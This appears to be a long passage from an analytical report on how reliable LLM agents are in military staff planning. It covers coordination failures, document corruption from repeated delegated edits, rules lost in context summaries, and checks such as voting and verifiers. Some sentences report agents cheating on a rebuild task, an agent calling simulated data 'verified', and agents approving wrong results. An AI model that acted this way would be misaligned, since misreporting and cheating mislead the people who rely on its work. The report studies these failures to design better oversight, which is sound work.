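| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent already failed on 53% of them. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of the teams' failed tasks to the single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. By the averages in the table, it is 1.2 for independent teams and close to 1.0 for the others. The amplification figure also did not predict performance by itself once they accounted for the teams' other features.

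A central check reduced some kinds of error. Agents failed to use information they already had at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. But misunderstandings and clashes over who does what rose from 1.8% in centralized teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones. If headquarters behave similarly, links between neighboring brigades will prevent some conflicts and create others.

The type of task made the largest difference. In financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time, centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, centralized teams lowered it from 57% to 28%, and independent teams lowered it to 17%. Gathering facts about 28 separate targets is more like the financial task, while the timetable for the ford is more like the Minecraft task.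 Splitting that timetable among several headquarters could therefore make it significantly worse.

However, the size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to military headquarters. The teams had an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, or roughly 3,600 words, and in Minecraft they used much of it on messages about work that a single agent could do in three steps. A headquarters can give its agents far more tokens. Its agents would also have separate files and commanders, whereas the agents in this study shared one environment.

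Earlier work traced many failures to the way people set up a team. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. In an earlier set of more than 200 runs, 42% of failures came from poor specification of tasks and roles, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from inadequate checking, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that MAST's creators concluded better models alone won't be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organization.

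The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites a scheme that divides errors in handoffs between agents into four kinds: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own system and found that agents failed to ask for clarification at a rate of 6.8% and withheld information at a rate of 0.8%. This suggests that, for a brigade, an agent guessing what an unclear order means is a bigger concern than an agent withholding information.

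### When every headquarters uses the same model

Because GenAI.mil is mandatory, staffs at several echelons may well use the same model. If they do, the brigade's agent would probably interpret the division's wording in the sense the division's agent used it, and neighboring brigades would be less likely to read the same sentence differently.

The drawback is that subordinates would be less useful as a check. Suppose each staff has a 30% chance of noticing a given error in the division's order. If the staffs notice errors independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the three brigades will notice it, and a more than 99% chance that at least one of all fifteen subordinates will.

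Now suppose all fifteen use a model that never notices half of the division's errors and has a 60% chance of noticing each of the others. Each staff still notices 30% of errors on average. But the chance that at least one brigade notices an error falls to 47%. Even with all fifteen subordinates, it can't exceed 50%, because they all miss the same half of the errors.

It is unclear how large these shared blind spots are in practice. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. That finding concerns agents that influence each other in discussion, whereas a shared blind spot would affect even staffs that had never exchanged a message. Discussion can also suppress a correct view. In one case in *Coordination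 as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority gave way.

Using different models is an obvious remedy, but it can lower the quality of the work. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Compared with teams that used only the stronger model, the centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, while the decentralized teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A division that wants a different view would probably do better to keep its best model for writing orders and use another only to check them. It could also give the checker different evidence, since even the same model may detect that the ford is too deep if it has the scouts' measurement as well as the old survey.

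## Keeping a plan correct through days of changes

The brigade's plan keeps changing after the battalions receive it, as the enemy moves, a road floods or the division changes a deadline. *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the U.S. Army's main operations manual, describes how the commander and staff continually revise the plan through fragmentary orders.

A fragmentary order follows the same sequence as the original order, according to an Army task sheet that the University of Toledo hosts. Whatever it leaves out stays in force, so the current plan is:

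current plan = operation order + change 1 + change 2 + … + change n

No single document necessarily contains that plan, so its readers may have to piece it together.

### Six changes in three days

Suppose the brigade has taken the bridge and must hold the far bank until the division crosses at 6:00 a.m. on the third day. In the original order, the boundary between the 1st and 2nd Battalions follows a stream. An agent drafts the fragmentary orders and keeps the other products up to date.

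| Order | Time | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 2 p.m. | The boundary moves 2 kilometers east, from the stream to a railway, which gives the 1st Battalion more ground | None |
| 2 | Day 1, 9 p.m. | No artillery fire within 500 meters of a school where civilians are sheltering | None |
| 3 | Day 2, 8 a.m. | The fuel point moves across the river | None |
| 4 | Day 2, 4 p.m. | The division will cross at 4:00 a.m. instead of 6:00 | The synchronization matrix still has air defense ready at 5:30 |
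| 5 | Day 2, 10 p.m. | The 2nd Battalion must patrol as far as its western boundary | The agent copies the boundary from the original order, so it is the stream again |
| 6 | Day 3, 1 a.m. | The artillery gets new targets to protect the crossing | The agent works from a summary that leaves out the school |

The error in the matrix is the easiest of the three to find, because comparing the products would show two different crossing times. If nobody compares them, the division crosses for 90 minutes without air defense.

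The boundary error is harder to detect because Orders 1 and 5 give different boundaries, but fragmentary orders are supposed to differ from earlier ones. A reader who assumes the latest order applies will conclude that the brigade deliberately moved the boundary back. The 2nd Battalion's patrols then enter, in the dark, a strip that the 1st Battalion is holding, and each may mistake the other for the enemy.

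Order 6 contains nothing false. The restriction on fire near the school still applies, because no order lifted it, but the agent that chose the targets no longer had it. The gunners will catch the mistake only if they check the new targets against an order from two nights earlier.

Even a low rate of missed updates adds up. If each of the six changes affects ten entries across the plan's products, and the agent has a 2% chance of missing each update, the chance that at least one entry is out of date is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%.

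### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage from repeated editing

DELEGATE-52 is the largest test of what happens when models edit the same document many times. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published it in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They ran 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

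Grading thousands of edits by hand would be expensive, so the test uses edits that a second instruction can undo. In one case, the model splits an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Each instruction starts a new session with no memory of the earlier ones. A full run consists of ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions.

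After each round trip, software compares the content of the result with that of the original, ignoring differences in wording. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows the percentage of content the three best models preserved and the percentage they would have preserved at a constant rate of loss.

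| | 2 interactions | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 87% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 79% | 72% |
| Average of the three | 95% | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| Constant loss of 1.4% per interaction | 97% | 92% | 87% | 75% |

The last row assumes a constant rate of loss and comes from solving x^20 = 0.75, which gives x = 0.986. The models actually lost more of the content early on, with 12% gone after six interactions, compared with 8% at a constant rate. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 was still losing content and ended with 59% of it.

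Results also varied by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it preserves at least 98% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met that standard for Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose. An operation order contains both, so models might preserve its tables better than its paragraphs.

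### Why the 1.4% average is misleading

In most runs, the document stayed nearly intact through some round trips and then lost a large part of its content in one, rather than losing about 1.4% at every interaction. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures, accounted for 81% to 86% of the three best models' losses.

Critical failures occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. The affected runs lost about 50 points to these failures, based on dividing the average loss from critical failures by the share of runs that had one. Smaller errors accounted for only 3 to 6 points per run. An average loss of 25% therefore mostly combines documents that are nearly intact with documents that have lost about half their content. The simulated vending-machine business that Chen and colleagues describe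 followed a similar pattern, making a profit in most runs and collapsing in a few.

A headquarters that checked only a weekly sample of the agent's edits could easily miss the one that ruined the plan. Comparing the plan before and after every change would be much more likely to catch it, because most of the damage happens in large, sudden drops in the plan's correctness.

A reader may not notice those drops. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. In the two Claude models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, like the boundary in order 5.

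### Tools, long documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic agent setup that could read files, write files and run code. All four did worse than they had without tools, by 6 points on average; GPT-5.4 fell from 72% to 68%. The agents had to read two to five times as much text, and they often retyped files instead of running code to make a precise change. GPT-5.4 wrote out the new file itself in about half the tasks.

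Longer documents degraded more, and the gap grew with each edit. GPT-5.4 preserved 97% of a 1,000-token document after two interactions and 91% after 20. It preserved 90% of a 10,000-token document (about 7,500 words) after two interactions and 60% after 20. A brigade order with all its annexes can easily be longer than that.

Most tests also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model did not need. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two interactions, but by 6 points after 20. Laban and colleagues chose extra files that would not interfere with the edits. The effect could be larger in a headquarters, where old fragmentary orders contain many outdated boundaries and times that look current.

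### How far the results apply to orders

The researchers have warned against reading too much into the 25%. In a May 2026 Microsoft Research post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. They say their basic agent setup does not represent systems that companies build for a particular job, which can include verification and human oversight. They also note that the test did not measure whether users got what they wanted.

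A round trip also can't show whether the first edit or its reversal caused the damage. And a model can score well by making only part of a change, since a partial change is easier to undo. A language model reviewed 12,409 edits and classified 17% as only partly done, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The edits in the test were probably harder than those most fragmentary orders require. Splitting and merging whole documents was among the most damaging operations, while local changes to text caused less damage. Moving a crossing from 6:00 to 4:00 is a local change, but reassigning half the brigade's companies is much more like the edits in the test because it affects nearly every annex.

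A model also preserved roughly 20 points less when it rotated through different edits and their reversals than when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times. Fragmentary orders call for varied edits, since one may move a boundary and the next a fuel point.

Newer models will probably do better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 15%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 72%. No one appears to have published a rerun with later models, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

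### What summaries leave out

DELEGATE-52 gives the model the whole document each time. An agent that works on a plan for days also builds up a long record of messages, tool results and its own reasoning. When this record approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the software running the agent usually performs compaction, in which it has the model write a summary, deletes the record and continues from the summary.

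Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested the effects of compaction on long programming and research tasks. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, which appeared once, at the start: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints when summarizing. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Some of this rise may come from differences between models, since those that needed many summaries may also have been the ones that left out more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never left out all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex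 left out an average of 2.73.

Yet the amount of compaction hardly affected the task scores of the two models that could read the most text at once. They could recover the goal and their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules were only in the text that had been compacted. Likewise, a headquarters that judges an agent by whether its target list is complete would not notice that the agent has lost the rule about the school.

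Summaries also often dropped prohibitions in 44 real coding sessions. A language model identified 269 instructions from users and checked whether the next summary kept them. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, they dropped 19%, or 25% when a different model checked. Salle and colleagues suggest that prohibitions get dropped because a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them.

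They did not show that losing a rule makes an agent break it. In their runs, the cheating began before the first summary, and an agent that is already cheating may have little reason to repeat the rule. Order 6 is different because its agent would have obeyed the restriction if it had known.

Summaries can also add things. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reviewed 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The model may then write a plan of its own into the summary, and afterward it can't distinguish that plan from an established fact. If the agent had only considered moving the boundary back to the stream, a summary could record that idea as a decision. The paper's remedy is software that checks each entry against the full history and removes unsupported ones. That would remove the invented decision, but it wouldn't restore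 the school if the summary had left it out.

The check needs the original record because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone. Keeping a copy may not be enough, since an agent has little reason to search for a rule when the summary doesn't show that one is missing. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, task scores did not improve.

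Models that can read more text at once need fewer summaries, but that does not give them a lasting memory. Chen and colleagues note that even a model with a very large limit remembers nothing from earlier sessions if each one starts blank, as it might when a new shift takes over. Keeping everything in one long conversation would avoid blank starts, but Laban and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed significantly worse when instructions arrived over several turns.

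### Three ways to update the plan

A staff can have the agent edit the existing text, regenerate the products from a structured record, or rebuild the whole plan from the log of orders.

If the agent edits the text, it should change only the affected words. Suppose each entry it writes has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If it rewrites all 600 entries in the example order for each of the six changes, it writes 3,600 entries and has a 97% chance of making at least one error. Changing only the 60 affected entries lowers that chance to 6%.

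*PatchWrite* (2026) compares small edits with rewritten sections in short scientific articles. Both methods fixed the original problem, but readers preferred the small edits in all 16 pairs when the facts had to stay the same. This was a small test with one model. The software has to enforce small edits, since GPT-5.4 often retyped whole files when allowed to. Small edits also don't fix an entry that the agent forgets to change. *LEDGER* (2026) addresses this by tracking which passages depend on each other. In the bridge plan, a similar system could link the new crossing time to the air defense row in the matrix.

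Regenerating the products from a structured record, as a staff can do for a single order, goes further because the agent doesn't have to remember to change each entry. In *PatchBoard* (2026), each agent changes the record by proposing a change to a named field. It can change only the fields assigned to its role and, by default, can't delete anything. A proposal can also include the value that the agent believes is current. In order 5, the agent would have submitted "stream" as the current value, and the software would have rejected the change because the record would have contained "railway".

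Software rebuilds the plan by applying every change in the log, in sequence, to the original order, without using the current plan or any summary. The staff then compares the result with the current plan. The log must include spoken changes, because fragmentary orders can be given orally.

| Error | Editing the text | Structured record | Rebuilding from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old boundary returns | Remains until someone notices | Software rejects it if the agent must state the current value | Returns again, because order 5 is in the log |
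| School missing from the summary | The restriction stays in order 2, but the agent may not read it | Remains in the record, and software can check every new target against it | The restriction returns to the plan |
| Matrix not revised | Likely to remain | Software updates it | The comparison reveals it |

Rebuilding from the log can't fix the boundary because the bad order is in the log. Each fragmentary order could prevent this by stating both the old and new values, for example "boundary moves from the railway to the stream". An officer could then see that order 5 reverses order 1 and ask whether the commander wanted that.

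A structured record is the best choice for daily changes, with small edits to the prose around it. Rebuilding the plan is more useful as a regular check, since it limits how long an error can stay in the plan. If each change has a 5% chance of leaving a hidden error, a plan has a 26% chance of containing at least one after six changes. If the staff rebuilds the plan after every second change and finds all the errors, that chance never exceeds 10%.

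## Briefings, wargames and rehearsals as error checks

A headquarters would have to add the check of rebuilding the plan from its log, but staff procedure already includes other checks. At set points, the staff briefs the commander, wargames the plan on a map or rehearses it with the people who will carry it out. In the three-state model, these checkpoints raise the recovery rate at a few moments instead of at every step, so it matters a lot how many errors each one corrects.

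### What each checkpoint can expose

The first seven rows of the table follow the order of planning and preparation, and the last two belong to the targeting cycle.

| Checkpoint | An error it can expose at the bridge | An error it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis brief | The staff plans to destroy the enemy company, but the commander only needs the bridge | The ford's depth comes from an old survey |
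| COA brief | The two COAs hardly differ | The drive time is half an hour too short |
| War game | The engineers reach the ford after the battalion | The enemy tanks have left the town |
| Orders crosswalk | The brigade attacks at 6:00, when the division wants to have the bridge | Both orders give the same wrong depth |
| Confirmation brief | A battalion commander thinks he may blow up the bridge | He correctly repeats a wrong time |
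| Backbrief | A battalion's own plan leaves nobody to guard the ford | Two battalions' plans conflict, but their commanders brief separately |
| Rehearsal | Nobody knows who tells the artillery to shift its fire | The bridge can't bear a tank |
| Target validation | The gun battery is inside an area where aircraft may not bomb | The database leaves out a nearby hospital |
| Target approval | The commander thinks the attack isn't worth the risk to civilians | The battery moved after the last photograph |

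Most of the errors in the right-hand column are facts that were wrong when they entered the plan. Briefings and rehearsals test whether the parts of a plan fit together and whether people understand it, but they don't check its facts against the real world, for example by measuring the river.

At the mission analysis brief, the commander hears the staff's conclusions and may never see the reports behind them. *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance* (Smith, 1998) describes a 1986 experiment by Berndt Brehmer and Roger Hagafors that illustrates the risk. Participants judged how ill a fictitious patient was from the opinions of three experts, each of whom had interpreted part of the evidence. When one expert was less accurate than the others, participants gave that expert's opinion slightly less weight, but still too much. The experiment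 found no sign that they had looked at the evidence themselves.

At the course of action (COA) brief, the commander can at least compare options. But an objection may come too late. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* describes a case at the US military headquarters in Iraq, where a visiting team from Fort Leavenworth told three senior planners that their courses of action were nearly the same. All three thought the process had gone too far to develop better ones, so the team helped run the war game instead.

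The war game is the checkpoint best suited to correcting earlier work. The Marine Corps Association chart lists refined intelligence products and staff estimates among the war game's results. However, staff estimates are also among its inputs, so a wrong estimate can pass through uncorrected.

A war game also can't test a function that nobody plays. Smith reviewed problems that observers repeatedly reported from two Army training centers in the 1990s. In one such problem, the operations officer usually concentrated on maneuver, while the artillery and air officers only watched the war game. If that happened in the bridge plan, the artillery's 10 determinations (2 COAs × 5 events) would go untested. Almost all the problems Smith analyzed involved work that staffs hadn't done rather than wrong judgments. He chose these cases because they showed cause and effect, so they don't show how common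 such problems were. They are also about 30 years old.

A Marine staff first checks that the parts of its own order agree, then compares the order with those of higher, adjacent and subordinate headquarters. Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* calls this comparison the *orders crosswalk* and places it before the commander signs the order.

In a *confirmation brief*, subordinate commanders explain the order back to the commander who issued it. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* explains that this can reveal gaps in the plan, differences between their plans and the issuing commander's, and misunderstandings of the intent. At a *backbrief*, which normally comes later, subordinates explain how they will carry out their own part. In *I Don't Know What I've Said*, the retired general Crissman (2022) presents both as ways to find out what people heard, which may differ from what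 the commander meant.

A rehearsal runs the units' actions together in sequence, so it can reveal conflicts that separate briefings miss. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older Army manual, warns that backbriefs find fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals, yet many task forces use nothing else. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) reports that the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and relies on them to compensate for incomplete or rushed orders. This is one experienced unit's opinion of its own method, but it suggests that rehearsals can repair some omissions as well as reveal them.

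Targeting has its own checks. In US joint doctrine, *target validation* means checking whether a proposed target still serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. *Target approval* is the decision to allow the attack. Both rely on the target's file, although analysts are supposed to vet the intelligence in it first. The number of targets limits how closely anyone can examine each one. If one officer worked around the clock to approve the thousand potential targets a day that Mark Montgomery estimated, each target would get about 86 seconds. With 30 determinations per target, that leaves less than three seconds per determination.

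### Finding an error is only part of repairing it

A checkpoint clears an error from the plan only if the staff finds the error, corrects its source and rebuilds every product that depends on it. The planners in Iraq found the error but did not correct its source or rebuild those products.

A staff can also fix one effect of an error without realizing that the error is still in the plan. Suppose the wargame shows that the engineers will reach the ford late because somebody calculated their drive at the wrong speed. An officer moves their departure forward in the synchronization matrix, which seems to solve the problem. But the wrong speed is still in the movement table, and the fuel trucks' timetable still depends on it.

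The chance of a reset is the product of the chances of the three parts. If a checkpoint reveals 70% of errors, the staff corrects the source of 80% of those, and it then rebuilds everything in 80% of cases, the repair rate is:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 45%

Lack of time reduces the last two figures. Smith points out that a commander who recognizes a biased recommendation would need a new COA to remove the bias, and a staff in continuous operations has no time to develop one. The U.S. Army article on corps and divisions describes staffs that have no formal way to quickly adjust how they divide the battlefield, so they usually wait for the next scheduled decision.

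Late checkpoints make this harder because more products need rebuilding. The brigade at the bridge issues its order at hour 12, and the battalions issue theirs at hour 20. If a rehearsal at hour 28 shows that the crossing time is wrong, the error is already in the battalions' orders and the companies' plans, and only eight hours remain to change them.

### What a second check adds

At 99% accuracy, the example brigade plan contains three errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance that none remains after the checks is approximately:

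P(no errors) = e^(−errors left)

Here e is about 2.718, and "errors left" is the average number that survive.

| Checks | Errors left on average | Plans without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5% |
| One that repairs 70% | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 41% |
| Two independent checks that each repair 70% | 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 76% |
| Two checks, but the second repairs only 20% of what the first missed | 3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 49% |

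The second check could have the same overall repair rate in both of the last two rows. If it repairs 91% of the errors that the first check also repairs, and 20% of the rest, its overall rate is still 70%. A staff that tested each check separately therefore could not tell whether a plan had a 76% or a 49% chance of being free of error. It would have to measure the second check on the errors that the first one missed.

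These figures assume that every repair fully corrects the plan and adds no new mistakes. With the 45% repair rate from the earlier example, even two independent checks would leave only about 40% of plans error-free.

### What happened in 95 failed agent runs

Agents also have trouble resetting after they discover an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, mostly from two systems. In 29 runs, a lead agent directed others that browsed the web, read files and wrote code. In 59, a manager assembled a small team of role-playing experts. The remaining seven came from a mix of systems.

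Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated each run by reading it in full and completing a form with 38 fields. Evidence against the error appeared in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those (60 of 68) no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error.

In 41 of the 60 runs with unused evidence, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not act on it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

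Of the 29 warnings, 17 came from the agent that had made the mistake or from its lead agent, nine from tools and verifiers, and three from other agents. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by planning again or retrying, and four of these responses removed part of the error. The equivalent for a staff would be to keep rescheduling the engineers without correcting the speed.

Agents also approved wrong results in 44 runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them and an invented fact in another 16. In six, it arose when one agent handed work to another. Some managers had given their teams a garbled or substituted task, so a checker that saw only the team's version could approve a good answer to the wrong task. An agent that reviews the brigade's order therefore needs the division's original order as well as the brigade's summary of it.

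Claude also judged which controls could have addressed each error. It listed an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use for 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task for 67%, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the outside world for 43%. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after being returned.

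Wang and colleagues did not test any of these controls or have people check the annotations. They did compare Claude's choice of where the error began with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The two were within one step in 59% of cases, although they answer slightly different questions. The 88% figure covers only failed runs.

A text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, also showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs by the first system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Content filters also cut off some briefs in MA-Bench, so a headquarters should check that a product that looks finished came from a completed analysis.

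### Voting on very small steps

Agent software can also check every step instead of waiting for a briefing. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Their system, MAKER, completed it without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model.

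MAKER makes one move per model call. The prompt contains the strategy, the last move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software repeats the prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, and doesn't try to repair them.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

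1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, the example brigade plan's chance of containing no errors would rise from 5% without voting to 97% with a required lead, k, of two and 99.97% with a lead of three. A lead of three would require about 920 answers instead of 300, a small increase for such an improvement. These figures hold only if the errors in separate votes are independent.

Meyerson and colleagues found that errors were mostly independent. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times. Over the full million steps, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were fully independent. Discarding malformed answers reduced these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, perhaps because the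 model wrote long answers when it had become confused.

Voting suits the puzzle unusually well because each prompt contains the exact position and the strategy, and each move has one right answer. It also suits calculating a drive time from a known distance and speed. Voting would not help locate the enemy reserve, because a thousand votes based on an old sighting would still place the tanks in the town where they were seen.

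### When a model is consistently wrong

Voting can fail even when the model has all the facts. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces trade places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces on each side, the solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, so 13 per side require only 195. The prompt again contained the strategy, and the software required a lead of three votes, as before.

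OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. It made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 16-piece version in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter 15-piece version, which contains moves it consistently got wrong.

On such moves, collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the voting formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and a 2% chance when it needs a lead of ten.

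Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, collects several votes on the next move. If the votes differ, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the software counts the votes for the next move in those longer sequences. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction that the model then detects. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. A war game can help a staff in a similar way, since they may see that a river crossing is impossible only when somebody works out what happens next.

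But LEAD doesn't look ahead when the first votes all agree, so a unanimous mistake still goes undetected. Using several models might catch more of these mistakes, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, though they did not test a mixed group.

### When agents prepare, play and review the plan

Suppose one agent prepares the mission analysis brief, another plays the enemy in the war game, and a third reviews the order. If all three rely on the estimate that the tanks are in the town, the commander gets three apparent confirmations of a single drone sighting.

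Three independent checks that each repair 70% of errors would leave 92% of plans free of error. If the second and third checks repaired nothing that the first missed, 41% of plans would be free of error, the same as with one check. The agents running the checks need different evidence, and preferably different models, because different job titles alone don't make them catch different errors.

People who use agents may also be poorly placed to catch the agents' mistakes. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in which a small number of students had access to a language model. The students used it most during mission analysis and were more likely to consult it on subjects outside their expertise. An artillery officer assigned to plan supply was much keener to use it than he would have been in his own field. The people who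 relied on the model most were therefore those least able to recognize a wrong answer. The evidence comes from surveys and usage records, and the study did not count errors.

Chapa and Cantu want teams to bring in AI output at set checkpoints, such as the initial mission analysis and the comparison of courses of action. The output could be a useful second opinion if officers write down their own analysis first, because an officer who starts from the agent's draft will find it harder to notice what the agent left out. Experts in the exercises often found the model's answers redundant, but redundancy is useful in a check because any disagreement gives the staff something to investigate.

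Agent-run checks are still probably better than none. Most divisions in Harrell's account skip COA analysis, and even an agent with the wrong estimate of the tanks could discover that the engineers will reach the ford too late. When people have time, they should probably run the war game themselves. The 101st Airborne's brigade used AI to draft products and spent the time it saved on longer war games. In the bridge example, the officer who plays the enemy could work from the drone crew's report, which includes the time of the sighting, instead of the agent's estimate.

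Commanders also need to learn how far to trust each agent. In later experiments that Smith describes, leaders did not seem to learn how much weight to give each staff member's judgment from experience alone, but they did seem to learn it from feedback on the team's process. He recommends a short review after each order. A headquarters could use this review to record which agent outputs were wrong and which checkpoint found them.

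It could also plant known errors in exercise plans to measure whether its checks are independent. If two independent checks each find 70 of 100 planted errors, both should miss about nine of the same errors. If both miss the same 24, the second check is finding only 20% of the errors the first missed. The planted errors should include outdated sightings and missing tasks as well as wrong times, because testing only for arithmetic mistakes will make the checks look better than they are.

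## Pairing language models with planning software and automatic checkers

Officers can war-game a plan once or twice before issuing the order, but software can test every draft. A verifier is a program that checks a plan against stated rules, such as a bridge's weight limit, and gives the same answer each time it checks the same plan. It uses only the rules and facts that people have given it.

Engineers combine language models with planning software and automatic checkers in three main ways. The model can propose plans for a verifier to accept or reject, translate the problem into a form that a planning program can solve, or call a scheduler or simulator while it works.

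### The model proposes and a verifier rejects

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) calls the first design LLM-Modulo. The language model drafts a plan, and a set of checkers, called critics, tests it. Hard critics check things that are either right or wrong, such as timing and resource use. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can themselves be language models. The feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of everything wrong, or a suggested repair. A controller combines the feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

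Suppose the brigade holds the bridge, and 480 of the division's vehicles must cross the river between 6:00 and 10:00 a.m. Eighty are tanks, which are so heavy that they must cross the bridge one at a time, taking two minutes each. The other 400 can cross it at 30-second intervals. Of those, 240 are armored carriers that could instead use the ford, which can take 60 an hour.

| Draft | The model's timetable | The verifier's answer |
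|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 480 vehicles cross the bridge at 30-second intervals and finish at 10:00 | Rejected: the tanks need two minutes each, so the crossing takes six hours and ends at noon |
| 2 | The tanks cross at one-minute intervals, and the last vehicle finishes at 10:40 | Rejected: the tanks are too close together, and the crossing is still 40 minutes late |
| 3 | The 240 carriers use the ford, and both crossings finish at 10:00 | Accepted |

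The first draft would get past many readers, because 480 vehicles at 120 an hour do take four hours.

In theory, retries help a lot. Suppose 36% of an agent's COAs are valid, as in the earlier example with twenty constraints. If attempts were independent and the verifier caught every error, ten attempts would produce at least one valid COA 99% of the time.

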